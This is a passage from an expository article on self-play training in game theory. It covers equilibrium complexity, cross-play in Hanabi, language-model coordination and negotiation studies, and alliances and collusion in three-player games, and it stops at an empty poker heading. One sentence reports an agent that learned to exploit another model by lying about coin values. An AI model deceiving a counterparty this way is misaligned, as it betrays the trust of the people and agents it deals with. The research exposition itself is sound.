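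So no algorithm can find an equilibrium in polynomial time for *every* game unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time (P = PPAD). Most researchers doubt that P = PPAD, but nobody has disproved it. The theorem concerns worst cases, so it doesn't show that any particular game, such as poker or Diplomacy, is hard. It also doesn't rule out learning rules whose steps are easy to compute but that take a very long time to converge.

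Allowing small errors or small changes to the game does not remove the difficulty. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) proves that, unless P = PPAD, no method can approximate an equilibrium in time polynomial in both the size of the game and the accuracy required. It also shows that, under a similar assumption about complexity, no algorithm is fast on average even when a little random noise is added to the payoffs of a hard game. The hard cases are therefore not just isolated ones, although the paper does not establish how common they are among games that people care about.

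### The boundary in 2026

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, connect the questions of learning and computation. They point out that the 2023 impossibility theorem applies only to the strictest definition of convergence. Under a weaker definition, which requires only that play from every starting point end at some equilibrium, rules that converge exist for all games, but every known one is too hard to compute.

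The rule that heads straight for an equilibrium can't be computed in polynomial time unless P = PPAD. Its first step gives a direction, and the equilibrium must lie along that line. Biggar and colleagues show how to search a line for equilibria in polynomial time, so computing even one step of the rule efficiently would be enough to find an equilibrium efficiently.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this holds generally, so that if some rule converges to equilibrium in every game and each of its steps takes only polynomial time, then P = PPAD. They prove a weaker version for rules that come with an easily computed measure of progress. If such a rule existed, PPAD would equal a smaller class of problems, which researchers also think is unlikely. The full conjecture remains open because a rule could need exponentially many steps even if each one is easy to compute. They also show that a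 common style of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and computes one step at a time, probably can't settle the question.

### Games in which self-play does converge

Despite these results, self-play can reach an equilibrium in some games. Hart and Mas-Colell list several classes in which uncoupled rules converge, including two-player *potential games* and *dominance-solvable games*. In a potential game, a single quantity tracks every player's gain from switching actions, as happens when both players always receive the same payoff. Players can solve a dominance-solvable game by repeatedly ruling out actions that are always worse than some alternative. Low-regret learning also reaches equilibrium in zero-sum games built entirely from contests between pairs of players.

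The two people sharing an internet connection are playing a dominance-solvable game. Whatever the other person does, a user waits 1 millisecond longer with the correct software than with the defective version. A user whose average regret is at most 0.01 milliseconds can therefore have used the correct version in at most 1% of rounds. Self-play reaches the equilibrium, but there both users wait 3 milliseconds when they could have waited 1.

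Self-play converges in practice in some games that belong to no class with a known guarantee. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018), in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, note that counterfactual regret minimisation had come very close to equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker, which has four cards and one round of betting. It had apparently failed in three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards and two rounds. With the strategies from that Leduc experiment, a player could gain up to 0.130 by switching to another strategy. When MacQueen and Wright repeated the test, the possible gain was at most 0.017 with the same algorithm and 0.013 with a faster variant.

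Checking for an equilibrium is much easier than finding one. For each player, a computer calculates how much that player could gain by switching strategies while the other players' strategies stay fixed. Designers can therefore test step 1 directly for games as small as Leduc poker, but six-player no-limit hold'em is too large for an exact calculation.

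## Two players whose interests are not opposed

Even if self-play reaches an equilibrium, the argument for trusting the agent needs two more steps. Equilibrium strategies from separate training runs must also form an equilibrium when paired with each other (step 2), and each strategy must guarantee its player at least the equilibrium payoff whatever the other player does (step 3). In general-sum games, both steps can fail even with only two players.

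### Two perfect agents that score nothing

MacQueen and Wright give a simple example in which two players each choose a or b. Each player earns 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two laboratories each train an agent for this game by self-play. One agent learns to always choose a, and the other learns to always choose b. Each scores 1, the highest possible score, when it plays its own copy, so switching could not raise its score. When the two agents play each other, both score 0. Each agent makes the same choice in every game, so lost correlation is not the cause.

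Always choosing *a* guarantees the agent nothing, unlike an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game. The agent depends entirely on its partner also choosing *a*, so step 3 fails along with step 2.

MacQueen and Wright measure this risk as *vulnerability*, which is how far an agent's payoff can fall below its training payoff when new players replace the ones it trained with. Here the vulnerability is 1, the agent's whole payoff. Choosing a letter at random, the maxmin strategy, avoids this risk because it matches any partner half the time, which guarantees an average payoff of 1/2. But two agents that choose at random average only 1/2 together, when each could have earned 1 by both settling on the same letter.

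### Hanabi and other-play

"Always choose a" is a convention, like keeping left on the road. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) says that a convention in the philosopher David Lewis's sense also sustains itself.

Self-play can produce much more elaborate conventions in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The players build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They see each other's cards but not their own. A player can use a turn to give a hint, such as pointing out all of a partner's blue cards. Partners who share a convention can put extra information into the hint, for example by using "blue" to mean "play your first card".

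Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents with each of four methods. They then tested the agents in *cross-play*, where agents from separate training runs play with one another:

| Training method | Score with own copy | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
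| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The ordinary self-play agents played very well with copies of themselves but very badly with each other. In one pair, an agent gave a certain colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took it as a signal to play the second. Card prediction, an extra task in which the agent learns to judge whether its cards are playable, made the agents rely more on what the hints literally showed.

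*Other-play* stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels. In each training game, the program randomly relabels the colours for each player separately, so one player's blue may be the other's red. Conventions then work only if they give no colour a special meaning.

Hu and colleagues explain the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they score 1 if they pull the same lever, or 0.9 if that lever is the tenth. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the first nine levers and scores 1 with its copy, but two separately trained agents match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Agents trained by other-play all choose the tenth lever because it is the only one that stands out, so they score 0.9 with copies and strangers alike. Other-play can't help in the game with a and b, because nothing distinguishes the two letters and every strategy averages 1/2 under random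 relabelling.

Twenty members of a board game club also played Hanabi with two of the bots. They averaged 15.75 points with an other-play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so its score with such similar agents was a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

Later methods almost closed the cross-play gap. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), for example, first trains agents without conventions, so that they take past actions at face value, and then adds further levels of interpretation. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents in two-player Hanabi. They scored 24.12 with their own copies and 23.76 in cross-play, but only 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows conventions that human players use. Agents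 trained by the same method were compatible with each other, but not with a partner who followed other conventions.

### Language models as partners

Language models might do better, because they learn from human text and can reason about a partner. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, using games simple enough to show exactly what goes wrong. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. The pair scores 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light, which doesn't affect the score, or give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal.

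Without an agreed code, the best choice is to remove the wall and earn 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro instead used "light on" to mean a cat, after noting that the choice was arbitrary. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "dog" as the natural meaning. Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, although it had no consistent code to share with its copy.

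A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to consistently remove the wall. In other games, the same instruction made them too cautious, and they took a safe option when they could have worked out a convention as they played.

Chirra and colleagues got much better results from newer models. Their models wrote a program for each game and spent up to two hours testing it against itself and revising it. The models were told to do well with independently written partners but never saw any. In one kitchen layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, ordinary self-play agents had scored 154 with their copies and −55 in cross-play. Programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 138 with their copies and 137 in cross-play. In Hanabi, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot, and 20.25 when the model was also given a written description of the bot's conventions. The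 bot scores 21.05 with its own copy.

Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that these models may coordinate partly because they learned from similar text. The objective also mattered, since more capable models had a *larger* gap between self-play and cross-play when told to maximise the self-play score instead. Greater capability can therefore produce either better partners or more specialised conventions, depending on the objective the designer sets.

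### The price of caution in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, step 3 holds but guarantees very little. In the earlier example of two people who share an internet connection, the defective software limits a user's wait to 3 milliseconds, while the correct version risks a wait of 4. Using the defective software is therefore both the equilibrium strategy and the maxmin strategy, and no stranger can make its user wait longer than in self-play.

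But if both users take this precaution, both wait longer than if neither had. In a zero-sum game, two cautious players can't both end up worse off, because the total payoff is fixed. In a general-sum game, an agent can be safe in the game-theoretic sense and still help produce a result that is bad for everyone, including itself.

Repeated play makes this conflict much less severe. Under *tit-for-tat*, a user starts with the correct software and then copies whatever the other person did in the previous round. Two such users each wait 1 millisecond every round. Against someone who tries to take advantage, a tit-for-tat user may wait 4 milliseconds once, but returns to the correct software only after a round in which they don't wait at all. Over any number of rounds, their total wait is at most 1 millisecond more than the maxmin strategy guarantees.

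Ordinary self-play often fails to find such strategies. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several families of language models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so the models would not recognise the game. All of them started out partly cooperative and drifted towards constant defection.

The researchers then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes the training update so that a learner that has recently done well favours actions that benefit the other player, and one that has done badly favours actions that hurt that player. The resulting agents behaved much like tit-for-tat players. They averaged 2.96 points a round with their copies, compared with 1 point without this change.

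### Low offers in the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game has a single round. One player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share of a sum of money, say $100. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing.

A responder who cares only about money is better off accepting $1 than rejecting it. In self-play, the copy playing responder can therefore learn to accept very small offers, and the copy playing proposer can learn to make them. If training ends with the proposer offering $1, the agent will have little reason to expect a rejection.

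People play quite differently. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. The averages varied a lot between experiments. For example, 21 participants in Peru offered 26% on average, while 11 in Japan offered 51%.

Responders reject low offers much more often than high ones. About half of responders reject offers below 20%, according to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026). *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024) gives a rejection rate of 90% for offers of 10%. At that rate, a proposer who offered $10 out of $100 would keep $9 on average. One who offered $40 would keep about $50, even if responders rejected 16% of such offers. The self-play strategy would therefore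 do badly with people even if the agent's designer cared only about the agent's own winnings.

In the ultimatum game, the proposer's equilibrium payoff in self-play is $99, but the proposer is guaranteed nothing, because the responder can reject any offer and leave both players with zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, any money an opponent gives up goes to the other player, so an opponent's irrationality or spite can't hurt an equilibrium player.

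Self-play doesn't always end with the lowest offer. *Ultimatum game* (2023) identifies a second equilibrium in a version with only two possible offers. The proposer makes the higher offer because the responder would reject the lower one. Rejecting it would lose the responder money, but the proposer never makes that offer. In *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which allowed several rounds of bargaining, self-play agents began with low offers and later made fairer ones to win acceptance. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* reports that simple learners also become fairer if they give weight to past experience and future rewards. Even so, the training doesn't ensure that agents will learn to offer what people will accept.

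### Self-play that worked with people

The best evidence that self-play can work in general-sum games comes from Liao, Tomlin and Klein's *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024). They used the game Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows only what the items are worth to them. The players exchange messages, then each privately submits a list of the items they want. If the two lists don't add up exactly to the items available, both players score 0.

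The researchers could change how far the players' interests conflicted. If the items a player receives are worth X to that player, and the other player's items are worth Y to the other, the first player's reward is:

R = X + λY

With λ = 1, both players want the highest total, so the game is fully cooperative. With λ = 0, each player cares only about their own items, and with λ = −1 the game is zero-sum.

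The model was GPT-3.5, which received the rules but no example games. In each round of training, it played 500 games against itself, and the researchers then trained it on the dialogues with above-average scores. They repeated this up to ten times, and crowdworkers, who earned more for higher scores, played 1,175 games with the models:

| Game | Partner | Score before training | Best score after training |
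|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | Copy | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| λ = 0 | Human | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| λ = 1 | Copy | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| λ = 1 | Human | 4.6 | 11.6 |

These gains are large, and most carried over to games with people, but the model mainly learned to follow the rules and stop making up items. With λ = 0, it reached a valid agreement in 13.3% of games with people before training and 76.5% afterwards. In the games with people that ended in agreement, its scores didn't improve as training went on. The experiment therefore shows that self-play can teach a model to complete a negotiation with a stranger, but not that it can teach the model to negotiate better.

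The zero-sum version performed worst. The model learned to list the items the *other* player should receive. This worked with a copy that made the same reversal, but in preliminary tests about 95% of games with people ended without agreement. The model had learned a private convention, much like the agents that always choose a or always choose b.

This result is consistent with the minimax theorem. A player can guarantee a score of at least 0 by claiming every item, because either the lists don't match or the other player has agreed to take nothing. Both players can do this, so the value of the game is 0, the same score they get when they fail to agree.

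Liao and colleagues suggest several reasons why self-play worked in the other two versions. Ten rounds may be too few for a model to overspecialise in playing with itself, and stronger language models may be less prone to this. A model trained on text by many people may also act like a whole population of partners. Starting from human text may have helped in the coordination game because the model and the crowdworkers already shared the conventions of English, so the model didn't have to invent a way to communicate. Human-anchored training deliberately preserves this common ground by penalising an agent for moving away from a model of human play.

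Some results suggested that more self-play could lower the model's scores with people. In the cooperative game, these scores began to fall before the tenth round. In another experiment with λ = 0, the researchers first trained the model on games played by GPT-4. Between the second and third rounds of self-play, its score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6, while its score with copies of itself barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.6.

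### Later results with language models

Several later experiments also found that skills from training carried over to new partners. In *MARSHAL* (2025), self-play on cooperative and competitive two-player games improved language models' performance in other multi-agent systems. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), models trained separately still met their objectives together in classic games, where they could exchange messages before acting. A negotiator in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) did well against stronger counterparties it had not met in training, but its success was in capturing a larger share of the gains from trade.

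Piche and colleagues found a clear failure in Trust-and-Split, a negotiation game they designed. In each round, two players divide ten coins, which are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. They exchange messages about their private values and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

If both players always claim all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If they always give all ten to the player who values them more, each averages 50 as the roles change. Models trained with ordinary self-play averaged 27.5. They truthfully told each other how much they valued the coins and then claimed every coin.

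Different rules probably explain much of the contrast with Deal or No Deal, where incompatible claims leave both players with nothing, so self-play rewards compromise. In Trust-and-Split, claiming more never reduces a player's own share in that round.

Agents trained to maximize the sum of both players' rewards averaged 49.9 with each other, but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which got 50.6. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 41.6 with copies of themselves and 26.2 against greedy agents, which got 30.0. A new agent trained against an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. A new agent trained against the larger model GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about whose coins were worth more.

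Two of eight training runs with Advantage Alignment still ended in greedy play. Piche and colleagues note that a worst-case guarantee is hard even to define in general-sum games, so their evidence of robustness comes from tests against particular opponents.

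## Three or more players: no guaranteed payoff, and alliances

The guarantee does not carry over to three players, even if the payoffs are still zero-sum. Ganzfried and colleagues note that any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game when you add a dummy player whose payoff offsets the other two players' total. For example, if two players each earn 1 for choosing the same letter, the dummy loses 2 when they match and 0 when they don't. An agent that always chooses a and one that always chooses b still both score 0.

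Brown and Sandholm point out that finding an equilibrium in a three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard as finding one in a two-player general-sum game, so hardness results for the general-sum problem also apply to the three-player one.

A dummy player is only a mathematical device, though. The guarantee might still hold when all three players make real choices under identical rules.

### The majority game

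It doesn't hold in the majority game, which von Neumann and Morgenstern used to show how much a third player changes. Alice, Bob and Candy each choose 0 or 1. If all three choose alike, nobody wins anything. Otherwise, the two in the majority win 1/2 each and the odd one out loses 1. Alice's payoffs are these:

| | Bob and Candy both choose 0 | Bob and Candy differ | Bob and Candy both choose 1 |
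|---|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses 0 | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Alice chooses 1 | −1 | 1/2 | 0 |

"Everyone always chooses 0" and "everyone always chooses 1" are both equilibria, because anyone who switched alone would lose 1. All three players flipping coins is also an equilibrium, because either choice then earns Alice 0 on average.

Suppose Alice's agent has learned by self-play to always choose 0. It scores 0 against copies of itself, which is an equal share of the total. If it meets two agents that have learned to always choose 1, it loses 1 every round, even though all three are using equilibrium strategies.

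Alice can partly protect herself by randomising. If she chooses 0 with probability p, she loses p on average when the others both choose 1, and 1 − p when they both choose 0. The larger of these losses is smallest at p = 1/2, so her maxmin strategy is a coin flip, which guarantees her only −1/2 on average. In a two-player zero-sum game with the same rules for both sides, each player can guarantee an average payoff of at least 0.

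### Measuring the risk from several opponents

When a fixed strategy faces several opponents, the worst case that determines its secured payoff is the same whether or not they coordinate. However they randomise, the result is a mixture of definite combinations, such as "both choose 1", and the strategy's average payoff over the mixture can't be lower than its payoff against the worst combination in it. Two opponents acting independently can therefore do as much damage as two who coordinate, if their choices happen to form the worst combination.

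MacQueen and Wright define vulnerability for any number of players. Let s be the list of strategies at the end of training, and let S′ be the set of strategy combinations that the new players might use. For player i:

vulnerability = uᵢ(s) − min over s′₋ᵢ in S′ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s′₋ᵢ)

If the new players in the majority game might do anything, "always choose 0" has a vulnerability of 1 and the coin flip has a vulnerability of 1/2. Assuming that the new players also learned by self-play doesn't lower the vulnerability of "always choose 0", because self-play can produce "always choose 1".

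MacQueen and Wright's game Offense-Defense shows that an agent can be vulnerable even when a perfectly safe strategy is available. One player, the target, can relax or defend. Each of the other two can attack the target or the other attacker. An attack on a relaxed target takes β from it. If only one of them attacks the target, that player loses β to the other attacker. Defending always gives the target 0.

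If the target relaxes while the other two attack each other, everyone gets 0. This is an equilibrium. If only one attacker switched to the target, it would gain β from the target but lose β to the other attacker, and the target gains nothing by defending when nobody is attacking it. But if both attackers switch at once, the target loses 2β.

Offense-Defense consists entirely of zero-sum contests between pairs of players, and low-regret self-play reaches equilibrium in games of this class. Step 1 of the argument for trusting a self-play agent therefore holds, but step 3, that an equilibrium strategy secures its payoff against anyone, fails. MacQueen and Wright prove that such games are safer if every equilibrium of the whole game is also close to an equilibrium within each pairwise contest. Offense-Defense lacks this property because either attacker would gain from attacking the relaxed target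 if that contest were the only one.

### Opponents who share a coin

Once a player can respond to her opponents' strategies, it matters a great deal whether they coordinate. Suppose Alice knows the probabilities that Bob and Candy will use in the majority game, but not what they will choose in any given round. If they randomise independently, she can always get an average payoff of at least 0.

To see why, let Bob choose 0 with probability b and Candy with probability c. The probability that both choose 0 times the probability that both choose 1 is bc(1 − b)(1 − c). The probabilities of the two ways they can differ have the same product. The probability of the less likely match therefore can't exceed the average probability of the two ways of differing. If Alice chooses the number on which Bob and Candy match more often, she loses 1 only when they match on the other number and wins 1/2 whenever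 they differ, so her average payoff can't be negative.

If Bob and Candy can both see the same coin flip, they can agree to choose 0 on heads and 1 on tails. Their choices then always match, so Alice is the odd one out half the time whatever she does. She loses 1/2 per round on average, and they each win 1/4. Knowing their plan doesn't help her unless she can see the coin too.

Two players who coordinate this closely are effectively one player, so the minimax theorem applies again and gives the game a value of −1/2 for Alice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern built their theory of coalitions on this idea, treating any group of players as one side of a two-player game against everybody else. When all three players act independently, there is a gap between the −1/2 that Alice can secure and the 0 to which her opponents can limit her. The minimax theorem rules out such a gap in two-player zero-sum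 games.

### The Lemonade Stand Game

An agent in the majority game has to choose among a few equilibria, but the Lemonade Stand Game, as Brown and Sandholm describe it, has infinitely many. Each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so rotating all the points by the same angle gives another one. If each player computes an equilibrium separately, their points are unlikely to be evenly spaced. A player can therefore lose with an exact equilibrium strategy, as Facebook (2019) notes in its account of the same poker research.

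*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) reports on tournaments with a simpler version. Three lemonade sellers each set up at one of twelve spots, numbered like a clock, on the beach around an island. If all three are at different spots, each earns $1 for every step to the next seller clockwise and $1 for every step to the next seller anticlockwise. If two share a spot, they earn $6 each and the third earns $12. If all three share a spot, they earn $8 each. The total is always $24, so an equal share is $8.

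The three players are in equilibrium when they set up at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, and each earns $8. Any rotation of this pattern is also an equilibrium. Suppose each player follows a different one, so that Alice picks 12 o'clock, Bob picks 1 and Candy picks 11. Alice then earns $2 and the others earn $11 each. She could have guaranteed herself an average of $6 by choosing a spot at random.

*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) shows that in some two-player general-sum games, two players who both play safe, by using maxmin strategies, each earn more than they would at any equilibrium.

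In the Lemonade Stand Game, though, the $6 a seller can secure is less than an equal share of $8, and two sellers can limit the third to that amount. If Bob is at 12 o'clock and Candy is opposite him at 6 o'clock, Alice earns $6 wherever she goes, and Bob and Candy share the other $18. In the tournaments of 2009 and 2010, nine teams entered programs that played for 100 rounds at a time. Two of the three sellers were opposite each other in 67.6% of rounds in 2009 and 96.7% in 2010, compared with about 23% for random play.

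The programs managed this without exchanging messages. Before the first tournament, an organiser found that a program that never moved could beat a variety of sophisticated ones. A seller who stays put is easy to cooperate with, because anyone can see where to set up opposite. Programs by different designers can therefore find an equilibrium together if they play repeatedly and at least one of them adapts, which a frozen self-play strategy can't do.

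The results also suggest that the worst cases may be rare in practice. A seller earned less than $6 in 14.8% of rounds in 2009 and 1.6% in 2010, compared with about 42% under random play. Two programs could have sandwiched a third that wasn't moving, but they seldom did. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that a stable partnership may have been worth more.

### When a player can count on an equal share

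Ge and colleagues asked what it would take to be sure of an equal share in a *symmetric* zero-sum game, one with the same rules for every player. Poker and mahjong are symmetric if the seats are random, and an equal share is then an average payoff of 0. They found two conditions that together are enough:

- All the opponents use the same strategy as each other.
- The opponents change their strategy slowly or not at all, and the learner uses observations of how they play.

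If every opponent uses the strategy y and the learner copies it, all the players are in the same position and their payoffs sum to zero, so each averages 0. The learner's best response to y must do at least as well as copying, so it averages at least 0.

Without the first condition, even complete knowledge of the opponents may not help. In the *minority game*, three players each choose 0 or 1, and the odd one out wins 1 while the other two lose 1/2 each. If Bob always chooses 0 and Candy always chooses 1, Alice matches one of them whatever she does, and loses 1/2 every time. Bob and Candy don't need to plan this or even know about each other.

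The majority game shows why the second condition is necessary. Suppose Bob and Candy always use the same strategy as each other but can change it every round. If they know whether Alice is more likely to choose 0 or 1, they both choose the other number, and she loses at least 1/2 per round on average.

When both conditions hold, standard methods work. Against opponents whose strategies never change, Ge and colleagues use a low-regret algorithm called Hedge. With high probability, its average payoff after T rounds falls short of an equal share by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T.

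If the opponents do change, the learner can copy what one of them did in the previous round. Copying would have averaged 0 in that round, so the learner loses only to the extent that the opponents have changed since. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the expected loss is at most (V + 1)/T per round, where V measures how much the opponents' changes alter the learner's possible payoffs over all T rounds. Ge and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

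Playing on a large gaming site can come close to facing opponents who all play alike. If a site with N users fills the other seats of an n-player game at random, facing those users is almost the same as facing n − 1 copies of the average user. The difference in expected payoff is at most 2(n − 2)²/N, or 0.0032 for a six-player game on a site with 10,000 users. This result depends on random seating and doesn't cover two friends who join the same table or two programs that share information.

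### Self-play against opponents who never change

Self-play trains an agent as if every opponent will use the agent's own strategy, so the agent learns nothing about the opponents it will actually meet. Ge and colleagues tested how much this matters by using opponents with a fixed strategy, which should be the easiest to learn about.

In the majority game, both opponents chose 0 with probability 0.49 and 1 with probability 0.51. Always choosing 1 earns about 0.01 per round against them, and always choosing 0 loses about 0.01. All the methods used Hedge to update the agent's strategy, and the researchers ran each one 100 times:

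| How the agent learned | Ended by always choosing 0 | Ended by always choosing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from scratch | 52% | 48% |
| Self-play, starting from the opponents' strategy | 48% | 52% |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from that strategy | 42–50% | 50–58% |
| Play against the opponents themselves | 0% | 100% |

Starting from a perfect imitation of the opponents hardly helped. The opponents' strategy is so close to the boundary between the two equilibria that chance events in training could lead the agent to either one. Penalizing the agent for moving away from the imitation, as in human-anchored training, only slightly improved the odds.

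The losses were much larger in a 30-player game with options A, B and C. When more than a fifth of the players choose A, B beats A and A beats C. Otherwise, C beats B and B beats A. The opponents chose A about 40% of the time and B about 60%, so always choosing B was the best response and earned 1.00 per round.

Every version of self-play instead learned to always choose C, and lost 12.67 per round. Among copies that are all learning, B does better than A, so A becomes rare. C then becomes the best choice, and everyone choosing it is an equilibrium. But the actual opponents kept choosing A, and under the scoring rules a lone player who chooses C has to pay almost all of them.

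Ge and colleagues designed both tests to expose these failures, so the results don't show how often self-play fails in games that people play. Learning from the opponents didn't produce a safe strategy either. An agent that always chooses 1 in the majority game will lose 1 per round if both opponents switch to 0.

### Alliance dilemmas

Two players can often gain at a third player's expense if they work together, but each has to trust the other. Hughes and colleagues study this problem by borrowing the idea of a *social dilemma*. Two players can each cooperate or defect. Both get R if they both cooperate and P if they both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The game is a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, and at least one of these is also true:

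- T > R, so a player is tempted to exploit a partner who cooperates (greed).
- P > S, so a player is afraid of being the only one to cooperate (fear).

An *alliance dilemma* is a social dilemma that two players face when the others' strategies stay fixed. The majority game contains one. Suppose Candy stubbornly chooses 0 every time. Alice and Bob can then beat her by both choosing 1. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell:

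| | Bob chooses 1 | Bob chooses 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1, 1/2 |
| Alice chooses 0 | 1/2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Bob chooses 1, Alice wins 1/2 with either choice, because choosing 1 puts her in the majority with Bob and choosing 0 puts her in the majority with Candy. If Bob chooses 0, Alice loses 1 by choosing 1 and nothing by choosing 0. So unless Bob is certain to choose 1, Alice is better off choosing 0, and the same is true for Bob.

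Hughes and colleagues simulated two learners facing a stubborn player in a rescaled version of this game. Unless the learners started out allied, both learned to choose the same number as the stubborn player, so the game ended in a three-way tie.

In the minority game, greed creates the dilemma. In Hughes and colleagues' version, a player who chooses differently from the other two gets 1, and a three-way tie pays 1/3 each. If Candy always chooses 0, Alice and Bob each want to be the only one choosing 1. When both learn to choose 1, Candy becomes the odd one out and wins. Both learners' payoffs tended towards zero, although they could have averaged 3/8 each by independently choosing 0 three-quarters of the time.

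To find out how common these dilemmas are, the researchers generated 1,000 random symmetric games with three players and two actions, and tried eleven strategies for the stubborn player in each, from never choosing action 0 to always choosing it. In 54% of the games, at least one of these strategies created a social dilemma for the other two players. The dilemmas were more common when the stubborn player was more predictable. These results suggest that alliance dilemmas are not rare, although one suitable strategy out of eleven was enough for a game to count, and random payoff tables may not resemble real situations.

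### Learning to sign contracts

Hughes and colleagues also tested neural networks in a longer game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each in their own colour. On each turn, a player gives one of these chips to someone else or throws it away. Whoever ends with the most chips wins a payoff of 1, and tied winners share it. If everyone throws all their chips away, each gets 1/3. Two players who give chips to each other can get 1/2 each and leave the third with nothing, but either could accept a gift and then give nothing back.

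Three agents trained together by ordinary reinforcement learning soon stopped giving each other chips and threw them all away. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that copied another agent's behaviour, the copied agent learned to give, and the two shared the win. So the learning method could teach an agent to cooperate with a reliable partner, but two agents that were both learning didn't become reliable partners for each other.

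The researchers then let the agents make contracts. On each turn, an agent could name a partner, an action for that partner and an action of its own. If two agents proposed the same contract, both had to carry it out. Two agents with this ability learned to exchange chips and consistently beat a third agent without it. When all three could make contracts, they competed for partners, and their rewards fluctuated as different pairs made deals.

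In another version, agents could break contracts, but they lost 1 point if they didn't do what they had promised within six time steps. This version was harder to learn because agents acted almost at random early in training, broke most of their promises, and soon learned to avoid contracts. To counter this, the researchers sometimes pushed agents into contracts during training. The agents first signed agreements to throw chips away, and only later to exchange them. They gave fewer gifts than under binding contracts, probably because they couldn't fully rely on each other.

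Contracts let two partners trust each other, but they don't help the player left out, whose payoff in Gifting falls from 1/3 to 0. In a zero-sum game, an alliance gains only at the expense of other players, so agents that are better at cooperating can also be more dangerous to those outside their alliance.

### Alliances, collusion and kingmaking

An *alliance* is cooperation between some of the players for their own benefit. Diplomacy allows alliances, and players expect them. *Collusion* is cooperation that the rules forbid or that the other players have been led not to expect, as when two poker players secretly tell each other their cards. Alliances and collusion can produce the same payoffs. Rules against collusion make some combinations of strategies less likely, but they don't raise the secured payoff of a fixed strategy, because opponents can still play the worst combination by accident.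 Facebook notes that poker players have little opportunity to communicate and collude, and cautions that methods that work in poker may not work in every multi-agent setting.

*Kingmaking* happens when a player who can no longer win decides which of the others does, and it requires no cooperation. In the Lemonade Stand Game, if Bob is at 12 o'clock and Candy is at 6 o'clock, Alice earns $6 wherever she sets up, so her own payoff gives her no reason to prefer one spot over another. But if she chooses 1 o'clock, Bob gets $7 and Candy gets $11, while if she chooses 5 o'clock, Bob gets $11 and Candy gets $7.

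In a two-player zero-sum game, two moves that are worth the same to one player are also worth the same to the other. With three players, a losing agent's moves can all be worth the same to it but matter greatly to the others, and self-play may then leave its choice to chance. In Gifting, once the first agent and its copying partner had learned to exchange chips, throwing chips away no longer earned the third agent anything, and its choices began to fluctuate at random. If the other two are tied and a player in that position still has a chip, it can give either of them the win.

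## Six-player poker: strong play without a guarantee

Poker is the main evidence that self-play can produce strong agents for many-player games without a guarantee. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned its basic strategy entirely by playing against copies of itself, using a method that earlier programs had used to win three-player poker competitions.

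### Counterfactual regret minimisation

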